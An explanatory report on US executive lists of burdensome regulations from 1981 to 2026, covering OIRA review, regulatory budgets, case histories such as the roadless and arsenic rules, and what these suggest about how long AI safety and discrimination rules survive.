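# Government lists of burdensome rules, and what they show about how long AI safety and discrimination rules last

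## What is an executive list of burdensome rules, and what does it change in law?

An executive list is a catalogue of rules that a government's executive branch compiles or commissions for review, challenge or repeal. US presidents have produced such lists since 1981, when Ronald Reagan created a task force to review existing regulations. Later administrations invited the public to nominate rules, set agencies a quota of repeals, or told agencies to review their own rules. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered a different kind of list, covering state laws on artificial intelligence.

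A listed rule, meaning any rule on such a list whatever happens to it later, binds people the day after listing exactly as it did the day before. At least one rule on the 2001 list was still in force twenty-five years later. The lists are among the plainest public signs that a government wants a rule gone, but it is easy to read too much into them when judging how long a rule on AI will last.

### Who makes each kind of law, and who can unmake it

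People use "rule" loosely for several legal instruments, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by another statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Regulation | A federal agency, using power that Congress has delegated | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; courts |
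| Agency guidance | An agency, to explain how it reads or will apply the law | The agency, usually at once |
| Executive order | The president | The same president or any later one; Congress, where the order uses power that Congress delegated; courts |
| State law | A state legislature and governor | The state; Congress, by displacing it; courts |

Most disputes are over regulations. An agency normally has to create a new one through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, with its terms and legal authority, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It then takes public comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later for a "major" rule (roughly, one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more), according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study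 by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress.

Repealing a rule requires the same procedure as issuing it. The *Regulatory Process Summary* (EELP, 2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, traces this requirement to a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts have typically treated suspending a published rule's effective date or deadlines as a change to the rule itself, which also requires notice and comment.

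An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that asking for comment first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO examined 116 major "interim final" rules, which take effect before the agency collects comments, from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of them, often because of the pandemic. Guidance needs no comment period, since it carries no legal force of its own. An agency can usually withdraw it in a day, though a court may still require reasons. The Department of Homeland Security used memoranda both to create and to end DACA, a programme that shielded people from deportation if they had arrived illegally as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the department from ending it, 5 to 4, partly because the department had not considered how much people had come to rely on the programme.

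The test in that case was arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which courts strike down decisions that an agency has not reasonably explained. The leading example, *State Farm* (1983), also involved a repeal. The Supreme Court threw out the road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for passive restraints in cars, because the agency had not dealt with the benefits of airbags or with its own earlier finding that such restraints saved lives. Under a later case, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets serious reliance on the old rule. This standard is not very demanding, but an agency in a hurry can fail to meet it.

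Congress has a quicker route under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then reject it by a fast-tracked joint resolution. The resolution does not have to give reasons, but it needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Once enacted, it also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Congress has only a short time to reject a rule this way, so rules from the last months of an administration are the most exposed.

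Executive orders are the weakest federal instrument in one respect, since a later president can cancel them with a signature. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, stresses a further limit, which is that an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. This limit matters most for state laws, which no federal official can repeal. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, when Congress says so or when the two conflict. A valid federal regulation can also preempt a state law, but a president's opposition to the law is not enough.

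### OIRA and the review of rules

Many of the lists come from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of February 1981 had OIRA review agencies' rules before they were issued, and required a cost-benefit analysis for every major rule. Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12291 (Ronald Reagan, 1981)* records the debate that followed. Murray Weidenbaum, Reagan's chief economist, argued that examining consequences leads to better decisions. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, replied that nobody knew how to measure the true cost of disease, and predicted "a political tool rather than a regulatory tool".

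In 1993 Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with the White House's *Executive Order #12866*, which, with amendments, still governs the process. Agencies tell OIRA what they plan, and OIRA reviews the "significant" actions. An action is significant if it may have an annual effect of $100 million or more, materially harm a sector of the economy, conflict with another agency's work, alter the budgetary effect of benefits or grants, or raise novel legal or policy issues. The agency submits its draft with an assessment of costs and benefits. OIRA then has 90 days to review it, with possible extensions, and the agency may not publish until OIRA finishes or the time runs out. A repeal is itself a new rule, so OIRA reviews significant repeals in the same way.

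OIRA rarely rejects a draft rule outright. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 450 completed reviews in 2025. OIRA cleared 325 drafts with changes and 23 without, and returned none. Agencies withdrew 86, 71 of them in January, when the presidency changed hands. Trump's February 2025 order extended review to independent agencies, and that May OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982.

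### Four kinds of list, and what listing does

Some lists begin with suggestions from the public. OIRA asks people which rules it should change and picks from the replies. In 2001, it chose 23 of 71 nominations.

A regulatory budget limits the number or total cost of the rules an agency may add and requires it to offset them with repeals, so the agency looks for existing rules to cut. The idea is as old as OIRA's reviews. The White House's *Executive Order No. 12498 and Presidential Memorandum* (1985) reprints the 1981 order, in which Reagan had the budget director prepare cost estimates for "a regulatory budget". Klawans (2026), in *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken*, reports that the current version requires ten deregulatory changes for each new regulatory one.

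In a rule inventory, an agency surveys its existing rules and sorts them into those to keep, change or repeal. Clinton's order asked every agency to set up a programme for doing this periodically.

Some lists, such as the planned catalogue of state AI laws, cover other governments' laws. The official who compiles such a list has no power to repeal anything on it.

Listing a rule usually has no legal effect by itself. A company that breaks a listed rule is still breaking the law, and a later administration can still prosecute. Reagan's and Clinton's orders both cover only the internal management of government and create no right enforceable in court, and Clinton's preserves the authority that statutes give to agencies. So a rule's place on the list does not give an industry group grounds to sue an agency for leaving the rule unchanged. The rule's defenders generally have nothing to challenge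 until the agency acts.

Listing a rule can change where officials put their time, and perhaps how keen they are to enforce it. When GAO followed up the 2001 list two years later, it found that agencies had changed many of the rules, or were changing them, but that in many cases it was "impossible to know" whether the listing had contributed. OIRA staff said some of the changes had begun with an earlier White House review. A list can also gain force from a separate measure, such as one that ties federal money or a lawsuit to it.

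### One rule from nomination to the present

In January 2001, in the last days of Clinton's presidency, the Forest Service adopted the roadless rule, which blocks logging and road building on about 59 million acres, or 30 percent of national forest land. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, nominated the rule for change that year, and OIRA listed it.

The Forest Service went through a full rulemaking and in 2005 replaced the rule with a process that let state governors petition for protections. In 2006 a federal court in California set aside the replacement and reinstated the 2001 rule, because the agency had skipped environmental analysis that federal law required. A judge in Wyoming twice ruled against the 2001 rule, and its legality was not settled until a federal appeals court upheld it in 2011.

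The Forest Service exempted Alaska's Tongass forest from the roadless rule in 2003. An appeals court struck down the exemption in 2015 because, as Bowers and Sheffner recount, the agency had not explained why a risk it had called prohibitive two years before the exemption had become "minor". Trump's first administration lifted the limits in the Tongass again, and Joe Biden's restored them. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves ahead to end roadless rule on national forests* (2026), the Forest Service proposed to rescind the whole rule on 18 August 2026, a quarter of a century after it was listed. Comments were due by 21 September.

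The legal status of other rules changes faster. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management limited the waste of natural gas by oil and gas drillers on public land. The next administration postponed the compliance dates, but a California court overturned the postponement. The administration then suspended parts of the rule, and the court blocked the suspension. The administration next rescinded much of the rule, and in July 2020 the court struck that down too, because the bureau had ignored the oversight reviews that had prompted the rule. Three months later a Wyoming court struck down the 2016 rule itself, so the rule would have counted as surviving in July 2020 but not in October.

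### Measuring whether a rule lasts

Durability means whether a rule stays in force, in substance and in enforcement, over a stated period. On any given date a rule is in one of five conditions:

- Kept: the substance is unchanged and officials still enforce it.
- Weakened: the rule remains, with a lower standard, a narrower scope or an exemption, as in the Tongass.
- Unenforced: the text stands, but officials have suspended its deadlines or stopped bringing cases.
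- Repealed: the text no longer binds anyone, whether an agency, a legislature or a court removed it.
- Restored: the rule is back after one of the losses above, through a court or a later administration.

The unenforced rules cause the most trouble for anyone counting, because they look healthy in the official code.

Survival rates also depend on where the count begins. In a hypothetical group of 100 nominated rules, officials list 30, propose to repeal 20 and repeal 12. Courts throw out four repeals and the next administration restores three more rules, which leaves five permanently repealed.

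| Count starts at | Rules in the group | In force at the end | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Listing | 30 | 25 | 83% |
| Proposed repeal | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Final repeal | 12 | 7 | 58% |

All four figures describe the same events. The end date matters as much, because on the day of the last final repeal, before any court had ruled, only 60 percent of the listed rules would have been in force. Political announcements tend to count cuts at an early stage. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026) gives a July 2026 figure for planned cuts, and a plan may still fail at any later stage.

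### AI safety requirements and discrimination rules

An AI safety requirement is a duty on AI developers aimed at severe or catastrophic harm, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents or submitting to audits. A discrimination rule is a duty not to treat people worse on protected grounds such as race or sex, and it applies to AI whenever an employer, lender or landlord uses it to sort people. Many discrimination rules are much older than AI. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 and OIRA put on its 2001 list, cover hiring methods in general, so they apply to a screening algorithm as much as to a written test. The most contested part of discrimination law is disparate impact, which lets a claimant show discrimination through unequal effects on protected groups, without proving intent. This matters a great deal for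 AI because intent is hard to find in a statistical model.

Some duties can look like both AI safety and discrimination rules. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which resembles a safety audit in form but targets discrimination. Transparency duties are harder to place, because a single published report on a model might cover both its usefulness to someone building a weapon and its treatment of different ethnic groups. Duties are best sorted by the harm that the legal text names. If the text names both harms, the duty belongs in both groups, and if a legislature later deletes only the part on bias, the duty has lasted as a safety rule but not as a discrimination rule.

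## How were rules chosen for the lists of 1981 to 2005, and what became of them?

Between 1981 and 2005 a rule could reach an executive list in two main ways. Under Reagan, a task force of senior officials named rules itself and later worked through suggestions from businesses and local governments. Under George W. Bush, OIRA asked the public for nominations and chose from the replies. Officials always gave cost as the main concern, but a rule's chances also depended a good deal on whether someone had already complained about it in writing. Listing a rule did not reliably lead to its repeal. Of the 23 items on the 2001 list, eight had ended in a final rule by May 2003, and two of those final rules imposed new requirements. For ten other items, no agency had proposed a change.

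### Reagan's task force, 1981 to 1983

Reagan set up the Presidential Task Force on Regulatory Relief on 22 January 1981, two days after his inauguration, and put his vice president, George H. W. Bush, in charge. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2010) lists seven other members, including the budget director and the attorney general, and names James Miller as executive director. Miller also headed OIRA, so the office that reviewed new rules also ran the search for old ones.

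A week later Reagan asked twelve departments and agencies to hold back, for 60 days, final rules that had not yet taken effect. He wanted time to review the "midnight" rules of Jimmy Carter's last weeks. According to the White House's *Materials on President Reagan's Program of Regulatory Relief* (1981), a packet for the press, the freeze covered 172 rules. When it ended, agencies let 100 go ahead and withdrew or held back the other 72.

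On 25 March Bush published two lists. One named 36 of the frozen rules, which agencies would keep on hold, and the other named 27 existing rules for review. The frozen rules were much easier to drop, because the administration had conceded in February that agencies would have to propose each change to an existing rule and take comments. Agencies were already withdrawing eight of the frozen rules on the day of the announcement, including a Labor Department rule that barred employers from paying for staff to join private clubs unless the club clearly did not discriminate.

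The 27 rules ranged from marketing orders for fruit and vegetables to hazardous-waste disposal, minimum standards for new houses, and the policy by which the workplace safety agency, OSHA, decided that a chemical causes cancer. Each came with a paragraph of reasons, most of them about cost or complexity, but officials had cost estimates for only seven. Budget office staff wrote that the lack of estimates for the other 20 was "one of the reasons they have been targeted for review". Officials listed rules they suspected of costing too much, usually before anyone had worked out whether they did.

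Three of the 27 rules were plainly about discrimination. One governed how the Justice Department coordinated the laws against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Another set the affirmative action duties of federal contractors, and the stated objection was that it demanded more of them than the Civil Rights Act of 1964 demanded of other businesses. The third required public transport systems that took federal money to make buses and key subway stations accessible to disabled people, which New York City expected to cost it more than $1 billion in capital spending alone. *Is Regulatory Relief Enough?* (Kosters and Eisenach, 1982) includes the transport requirement among the initiatives that agencies had dropped by then. The contractor programme was still in force in 2001, when OIRA listed part of it again.

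The sources of the candidate rules are clearer for the later lists than for the first. On the day he announced the March lists, Bush signed about 100 letters to unions, businesses, trade associations, state and local governments and academics, asking which rules to change. The answers came too late to shape the March lists, although Bush acknowledged in his letter to small-business groups that some groups had already sent the task force their own reports. He asked each small-business group for its ten top priorities, with a one-page summary of each that included "defensible" estimates of both costs and benefits. Hundreds of replies had arrived by June. Kosters and Eisenach recount that these replies led to a list of 39 regulatory and paperwork items on 12 August.

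The car list of 6 April was meant to help an industry in trouble. American car makers had lost $4.3 billion in 1980, and more than 180,000 of their workers were on indefinite layoff. Reagan's two task forces, one on the car industry and one on regulation, worked with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road-safety agency to find rules to relax. The two agencies gave notice that they would rescind, revise or repropose 34 rules, and estimated that this would save more than $1.3 billion in capital for the industry and $8 billion for consumers over five years. Kosters and Eisenach thought the timing was a mistake, because Congress was then debating whether to protect car makers from imports, and the list looked like another favour to the industry. The Supreme Court overturned the best-known repeal of that year, that of the passive-restraint rule, in *State Farm*.

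Kosters and Eisenach counted 100 rules on the three lists of 1981 and reported that agencies had taken "some action" on 38 of them by the end of the year. DeMuth, who had taken over as executive director, counted 111 rules early in 1982 in *A Strong Beginning on Reform*. He expected agencies to finish about half the reviews by the middle of the year and most by the end of it. He wrote that some repeals were harder because, where health or safety was at stake, the administration would face accusations of "having blood on its hands". In February 1982 the administration announced another round, aimed at the concerns of small businesses, according to a speech held by the Reagan Library (1982).

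The savings that the task force claimed are uncertain. By June 1981 the administration counted 181 acts of regulatory relief, worth $15.5 billion to $18.6 billion in one-time costs and $5.5 billion to $6 billion a year. The budget office staff who compiled the tally acknowledged its weaknesses. They had estimates for only 55 of the 181 items, which they described as "some arguably trivial and some very important", and some items were only plans to review a rule. Outside the car package, the estimates were generally based on eliminating the whole rule. The tables had no column for the benefits that the public might lose.

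Over ten years, without discounting, those sums come to between $70 billion and $80 billion. When the task force closed in 1983, Bush put the savings at $150 billion over the next decade, according to Time's *A balance sheet on Reagan's efforts to deregulate America*. The task force had taken on more rules since June 1981, so the higher figure is possible. But it was a forecast by the people who ran the programme, and it depended on the changes lasting ten years.

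The effort continued after the task force's first term. The White House order of 1985 directed agencies to follow the policy guidelines in the task force's final report of 11 August 1983, and Reagan revived the task force in December 1986.

In these years, some rules that no list mentioned were also moving towards "unenforced", one of the five conditions set out earlier. Kosters and Eisenach found that in 1981 the product-safety agency recalled fewer products, OSHA made fewer inspections and EPA brought fewer enforcement actions. They estimated that the regulatory agencies' 1982 budgets and staff were about 10 percent below what Carter had planned.

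### The 2001 nominations

Twenty years later, OIRA asked the public to name rules that the government could rescind or change to increase net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs. Congress had required the budget office to include "recommendations for reform" in its report on the costs and benefits of regulation. But according to GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), OIRA said in its draft of May 2001 that it did not have enough information to recommend changes to particular rules.

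OIRA received 71 suggestions from 33 commenters, covering 17 agencies. The Mercatus Center, which nominated the roadless rule, supplied 44 of them. OIRA rated a suggestion "high priority" if it was inclined to agree, "medium" if it needed more information, and "low" if it was not convinced. It rated 23 high priority, 14 of them from Mercatus (one jointly with an association of city water utilities). Most of the other nine came from employers' and industry groups, such as the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, though the City of Austin and Notre Dame University each submitted one.

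OIRA published the grades and the name of every nominator, but not how it had chosen. Its staff later described the process to GAO as informal and "bottom-up". Desk officers, the analysts who handle particular agencies' rules, looked first at the nominations they knew best and made preliminary choices. Branch chiefs and others reviewed these, and the head of OIRA made the final decision. The account includes no scoring system or cost threshold.

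The table sorts the 23 by the harm or interest that each one concerns, with its position in May 2003 as GAO recorded it.

| Group | What OIRA listed | Position in May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Working hours of truck and bus drivers | Final rule in April 2003, with buses exempt |
| Health | Arsenic in drinking water | Kept at the stricter level |
| Health | Trans fats on food labels | Draft final rule under review at OIRA |
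| Health | Benefit estimates behind drinking-water rules | No rule change; OIRA was addressing the point in new guidance on analysis |
| Health | Companies' duty to report substantial chemical risks | Unchanged; EPA was working on clarifications |
| Environment | Energy efficiency of air conditioners | Replaced, with a 20 percent improvement instead of 30 |
| Environment | Hardrock mining on public land | Final rule removed several provisions |
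| Environment | Snowmobiles in Rocky Mountain National Park | Proposal still under internal review |
| Environment | Clean-up of polluted rivers and lakes | EPA withdrew the rule in March 2003 |
| Environment | Guidance on economic incentives for cleaner air | Unchanged |
| Environment | Pollution controls on modified industrial plants | Final rule loosened them; EPA was reconsidering parts |
| Environment | Pollution from large livestock farms | Final rule, weaker than the proposal |
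| Environment | Roadless areas in national forests | Unchanged, in litigation |
| Environment | Planning in national forests | Proposal to loosen, December 2002 |
| Environment | Mixtures that count as hazardous waste | Proposal to widen exemptions, April 2003 |
| Discrimination | Equal opportunity survey of federal contractors | Unchanged; an outside study was due in 2004 |
| Discrimination | Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures | Unchanged; agencies were still discussing them |
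| Other | Privacy of medical records | Final rule dropped the requirement for prior consent |
| Other | "Helpers" on federal construction projects | Labor Department decided against a change |
| Other | Student aid rules for colleges | Final rule cut paperwork |
| Other | Certification of jobs for immigrant workers | Proposal to simplify, May 2002 |
| Other | Overtime pay and bonuses | Labor Department was considering a change |
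| Other | Records and notices for family and medical leave | Labor Department was considering a change |

On this count, eight of the 23 items had ended in a final rule, five were waiting for one, and ten had seen no formal step towards a change. In six of the eight, an agency had loosened or withdrawn an existing rule. The other two, on drivers' hours and livestock farms, were among four items that were only proposals when OIRA listed them. Both became final in a narrower form, though the livestock rule still more than tripled the number of farms that needed a permit.

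OIRA published its list in December 2001, after agencies had already made decisions on two of the rules. The Interior Department had finished cutting back the mining rule in October, and EPA had announced its decision on arsenic the same month. Five of the 23 were late Clinton rules that the new administration had delayed in January 2001, so officials were already looking at them before the public commented.

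The groups fared differently, but the numbers are so small that the comparison is only suggestive. Environmental rules made up ten of the 23 and five of the eight final rules. No agency had weakened any of the four health items. Only the rule on drivers' hours was a safety rule in the narrow sense of preventing accidents.

Neither discrimination rule had changed. Both nominations came from the Equal Employment Advisory Council, an employers' group, and both were narrower than they sound. The council complained that the contractor survey was burdensome and poor at identifying firms to audit. For the Uniform Guidelines, it wanted a standard definition of a "job applicant" that would spare employers the work of collecting data on race and gender. The four federal bodies responsible for the Guidelines had been meeting on the question for more than three years, and the budget office asked them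 to settle it by the end of September 2003.

Data on applicants matter because it is hard to show unequal effects without a count of who applied. But no one in the 2001 round had asked OIRA to abolish the Guidelines, so their survival is little evidence of whether they would have withstood a real attempt. The Reagan administration had been more ambitious. In 1985 Clarence Thomas, then chairman of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, called the Guidelines "conceptually unsound" and promised major changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). They were still in place when OIRA listed them sixteen years later. The commission's 2026 agenda includes an item to rescind their interpretive parts, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

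Four programmes on the March 1981 list were also on the 2001 list: national forest planning, the definition of hazardous waste, wage rules on federal construction, and the equal opportunity duties of contractors. The objections in 2001 were to different details, and agencies had rewritten some of the rules in between. But all four programmes had survived the two decades, including eight years under the president whose task force had listed them.

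### Arsenic, the rule that stayed

In January 2001 EPA cut its limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In May the new administration delayed the rule to review the science and the costs. Mercatus and the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, whose members would have to pay for much of the treatment, nominated the rule, arguing that its benefits did not justify its costs.

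In September the National Academy of Sciences reported that even low levels of arsenic can raise cancer rates. In October EPA announced that it would keep the limit at 10. OIRA still included the rule in its high-priority group that December. A year later OIRA cited the arsenic rule as one it had agreed to leave alone, at least for the time being, after hearing EPA's case.

The nominators' case rested on weighing costs against benefits, and the Academy's report strengthened the evidence for the benefits. To defend a weaker standard in court after the report, EPA would have had to explain why it was setting aside new findings about cancer from tap water by the body the government turns to for scientific advice. Few listed rules get such support. The air-conditioner standard, for example, protected consumers from higher energy bills, and the Energy Department could lower it by saying that the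 stricter level was not economically justified.

The City of Austin had asked OIRA to change how EPA estimates the benefits of drinking water rules, including how it values a reduced risk of death and how it treats the long delay between exposure and illness. OIRA said it was taking up these points in its new guidance on economic analysis. Such a change leaves existing limits in place but makes new ones harder or easier to justify, so it would not appear in a count of repealed rules.

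### The later rounds

OIRA ran the exercise again in March 2002 and changed most of what critics had objected to. It asked for reforms to extend or expand existing programmes as well as to cut them, and it invited comments on agency guidance. About 1,700 individuals, firms and organisations replied, with suggestions on 267 regulations and 49 guidance documents. Most wanted rules made more flexible or removed, but more than a quarter asked for stricter or new ones. Many of the 23 items from 2001 appeared again.

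This time OIRA left the ranking to the agencies, saying that there were too many nominations and that the agencies knew the subjects better. It suggested three tests: efficiency, fairness, and whether the agency could make the change under its existing powers. It also asked the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy to identify rules that burdened small firms without good reason. Agencies were to finish a first review by the end of February 2003, and an OIRA official told GAO that the agencies would make the final choice.

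That arrangement makes a list more open but probably less of a threat, because the agency that wrote a rule also decides whether a complaint about it deserves attention. In 2004 and 2005 OIRA held another round, limited to rules that affect manufacturers. As with the car list of 1981, the industry was chosen before the rules.

### Did industry write the lists?

Critics had made this charge from the start. Washington Monthly's *Reagan's Regulatory Report Card* (1982) took the word "relief" in the task force's name to mean that the group's job was to remove as many rules as possible, regardless of merit. During Bush's presidential campaign, a consumer group called him "private industry's mentor and surrogate" in the fight against health and safety rules. His spokesman called this "political gamesmanship", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Campaign '88* (1988). In the 2001 round, critics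 complained that a single research centre had supplied most of the nominations.

OIRA answered that the problem, if there was one, was that "other potential commenters were silent". The figures partly support this. OIRA gave high priority to similar shares of Mercatus's nominations (14 of 44, or 32 percent) and everyone else's (nine of 27, or 33 percent). Mercatus dominated the list because it made so many nominations, covering every rule on which it had commented since 1997. An organisation without a stock of finished analyses had little chance of matching that in one comment period. The bias, if it was one, was towards organisations already equipped to respond, and OIRA could have foreseen it.

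OIRA also denied any "implicit or explicit intent to target environmental rules". It had given high priority to 13 of the 33 environmental rules that people nominated, including three that the table above puts under health. That is 39 percent, compared with 26 percent of the other nominated rules, but with only 71 nominations the gap could easily be chance. OIRA added that some of the 13 were already priorities for the administration, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the list reflected the public's concerns and not its own.

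Its stronger defence was the net-benefit test, which can favour stricter rules as well as looser ones. The trans fat item is the best evidence of this. Mercatus had complained that the proposed food label misled people by treating trans fats as a kind of saturated fat. OIRA responded by urging the government to give the labelling rule greater priority, and by May 2003 the Food and Drug Administration had a final version ready for review. But this was one case out of 23. Requests for stricter rules became common only in 2002, after OIRA said it wanted them.

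GAO also looked for outside influence in 85 draft rules that OIRA reviewed in the year to June 2002. OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of those 25, and in seven cases OIRA's recommendations were similar to theirs. GAO could not tell whether the contacts had made any difference, since OIRA might have reached the same view alone.

Aircraft repair companies asked OIRA to send back a rule on repair stations so that the aviation agency could start a new round of proposals. OIRA briefly returned the rule over a trade question, then approved it without the changes the companies wanted.

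Car makers did better with a rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The road-safety agency's draft would eventually have required a sensor in each tyre. The manufacturers wrote to OIRA in October 2001 in favour of also allowing a cheaper system that works through the anti-lock brakes. In February 2002 OIRA returned the draft and asked for a formal analysis of that option, and the final rule of June 2002 allowed both systems until late 2006. In August 2003 a federal appeals court held that the rule was arbitrary and capricious, and contrary to the intent of the tyre safety law.

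## Which rules does a regulatory budget put at risk?

A regulatory budget gives agencies a numerical target and leaves them to find the rules to cut, whereas the lists of 1981 to 2005 started from complaints about particular rules. In theory, a budget threatens the rules that cost companies most, however much good they do, and anything that is quick to withdraw. The results since 2025 fit that theory only loosely. Environmental rules barely appeared in the first year's accounts, and the Labor Department withdrew 15 documents on discrimination by federal contractors in a year when it owed no offsets.

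### Two for one, then ten for one

Trump signed Executive Order 13771 on 30 January 2017. It required an agency that proposed or issued a new regulation to identify two existing ones for repeal and to offset the new costs by cutting existing costs. Biden ended this regulatory budget by revoking the order on his first day in office.

Trump brought the budget back on 31 January 2025, requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. Under Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), the net cost of the rules that agencies finished in fiscal year 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the budget director gives each agency a yearly cost allowance. An agency may exceed it only if the law requires this or the director approves in writing. The order's definition of "regulation" includes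 guidance, memoranda and policy statements.

*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), issued by Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, defines regulatory actions more narrowly than deregulatory ones. A "regulatory action" is a final rule or guidance document that is significant under Clinton's 1993 order and costs more than zero. A "deregulatory action" is any final action with a total cost below zero, significant or not. Withdrawing guidance, simplifying a form, or making a rule cheaper without repealing it can all count as deregulatory actions. Agencies can also count proposals left over from the previous administration if they formally withdraw them, though this adds nothing to their cost savings.

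The actions in OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, the full list for fiscal 2025, include ending the policy that made airline passengers take off their shoes, allowing imports of fresh wasabi from Indonesia, and moving several veterans' claim forms to a website. More than half of the Agriculture Department's 73 actions concerned Forest Service manuals on grazing and rangeland, many of them for a single region or forest.

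Agencies can keep surplus actions and savings indefinitely, and one part of a department can use another part's surplus. Transfers between agencies need the budget director's approval.

The order exempts rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration matters, and rules on an agency's own organisation and staff. The budget director must also exempt rules that impose minimal costs, and any rule that the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks him to exempt. An agency can issue a rule first in an emergency, or when Congress or a court has set a deadline, but must generally offset its costs afterwards. OIRA has mentioned a possible exemption for rules that save the government a lot of money. Agencies had claimed it for two proposed rules as of an issue of *Week in Regulation* (2026), a bulletin from the American Action Forum,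 a centre-right think tank.

An agency that misses its targets must send the budget director a plan for catching up within 30 days.

### How OIRA counts the costs

OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats every rule and every repeal as permanent unless the agency gives a specific reason to assume otherwise. OIRA discounts future costs at 7 percent a year, which makes the present value of a constant annual cost about 14 times the yearly figure. A rule that costs $200 million a year therefore counts as $2.9 billion. A one-year delay that saves $200 million once counts as only $200 million, the equivalent of $14 million a year in perpetuity. OIRA then discounts everything back to 2024. The method stops an agency from offsetting a permanent burden with a short delay, which seems sensible.

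The assumption that repeals are permanent is much harder to accept, because courts and later administrations have often restored rules. If the next administration restored a rule after four years, companies would have saved about 24 percent of the recorded amount, which assumes a permanent saving and a 7 percent discount rate. If a court strikes down a repeal, the agency has no set correction to make, since Clark left such cases for OIRA to settle one at a time.

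The budget does not count a rule's benefits, either when an agency issues the rule or when it repeals it. Clark gave the example of a safety rule that reduces medical bills. If the agency counted the avoided bills as a benefit when it issued the rule, it cannot count the extra bills as a cost when it repeals the rule. The same applies to the fuel that drivers save under an efficiency standard. Clark reminded agencies that Clinton's order still requires them to weigh the benefits and costs of each rule. Benefits therefore still bear on whether a rule is worth having, but they do not affect how much of the budget it uses.

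### An invented example

Suppose that a safety agency wants factories to fit guards to a type of machine from 2027. All the figures here are invented. The guards cost $50 million a year and prevent injuries worth $400 million a year, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit review easily. Its entry in the budget is

$50 million ÷ 0.07 ÷ 1.07³ ≈ $583 million.

The calculation doesn't count the rule's $400 million in benefits. A rule with the same cost and no benefits would also need to be offset by ten deregulatory actions that together save at least $583 million. The agency can choose from these rules, and any repeal would also take effect in 2027.

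| Existing rule | Cost a year | Benefits a year | Room it frees in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on workers' exposure to a solvent | $60 million | $180 million | $700 million |
| Outdated equipment standard | $30 million | $10 million | $350 million |
| Quarterly reporting form | $10 million | $4 million | $117 million |
| Each of 12 guidance documents on discrimination | $0.1 million | No estimate | $1 million |

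The public would be better off without the equipment standard and the form, which together cost $26 million a year more than they are worth, but repealing them frees only $467 million. Repealing the solvent limit covers all the required savings by itself, and withdrawing nine guidance documents makes up the required number of repeals. The withdrawals are quick and only the solvent limit needs a rulemaking, but the public loses a rule worth $120 million a year more than it costs.

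The public still gains overall, because the machine guards are worth a net $350 million. It would gain more if the agency added the guards and kept the solvent limit, whether or not it also dropped the two bad rules. If the agency cannot find the offsets and gives up on the guards, the public loses the full $350 million.

The law makes this trade harder than it looks from the costs alone. Clark told agencies that the need for an offset must not be any part of the reason for a deregulatory action. The agency would have to defend removing the solvent limit on its merits, under arbitrary-and-capricious review, and that would be harder if the record showed benefits three times as large as costs. So the budget gives officials a strong motive to look at an expensive rule but no legal ground for removing it. They can withdraw the guidance documents much more easily. On this reasoning, the budget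 should threaten costly safety and environmental rules mainly through its accounting of costs, and cheap discrimination rules through its count of actions.

### Costly safety and environmental rules

OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* lists the official fiscal 2025 results by agency. The table shows the agencies with the largest savings and those that matter most for safety, the environment and discrimination.

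| Agency | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Claimed savings (present value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 118 | 0 | $128.6 billion |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7 billion |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | 2 | $19.3 billion |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 18 | 1 | $485 million |
| Transportation | 78 | 0 | $23 million |
| Justice | 15 | 0 | $3 million |
| Labor | 26 | 0 | $0 |
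| Federal Housing Finance Agency | 12 | 0 | $0 |
| Commerce | 9 | 0 | $0 |
| All agencies | 646 | 5 | $211.8 billion |

EPA, which writes some of the most expensive rules in government, supplied about 0.2 percent of the savings. Transportation, which regulates cars, aircraft and pipelines, supplied almost none, and Labor, which includes OSHA, recorded none. These figures strongly contradict the first prediction.

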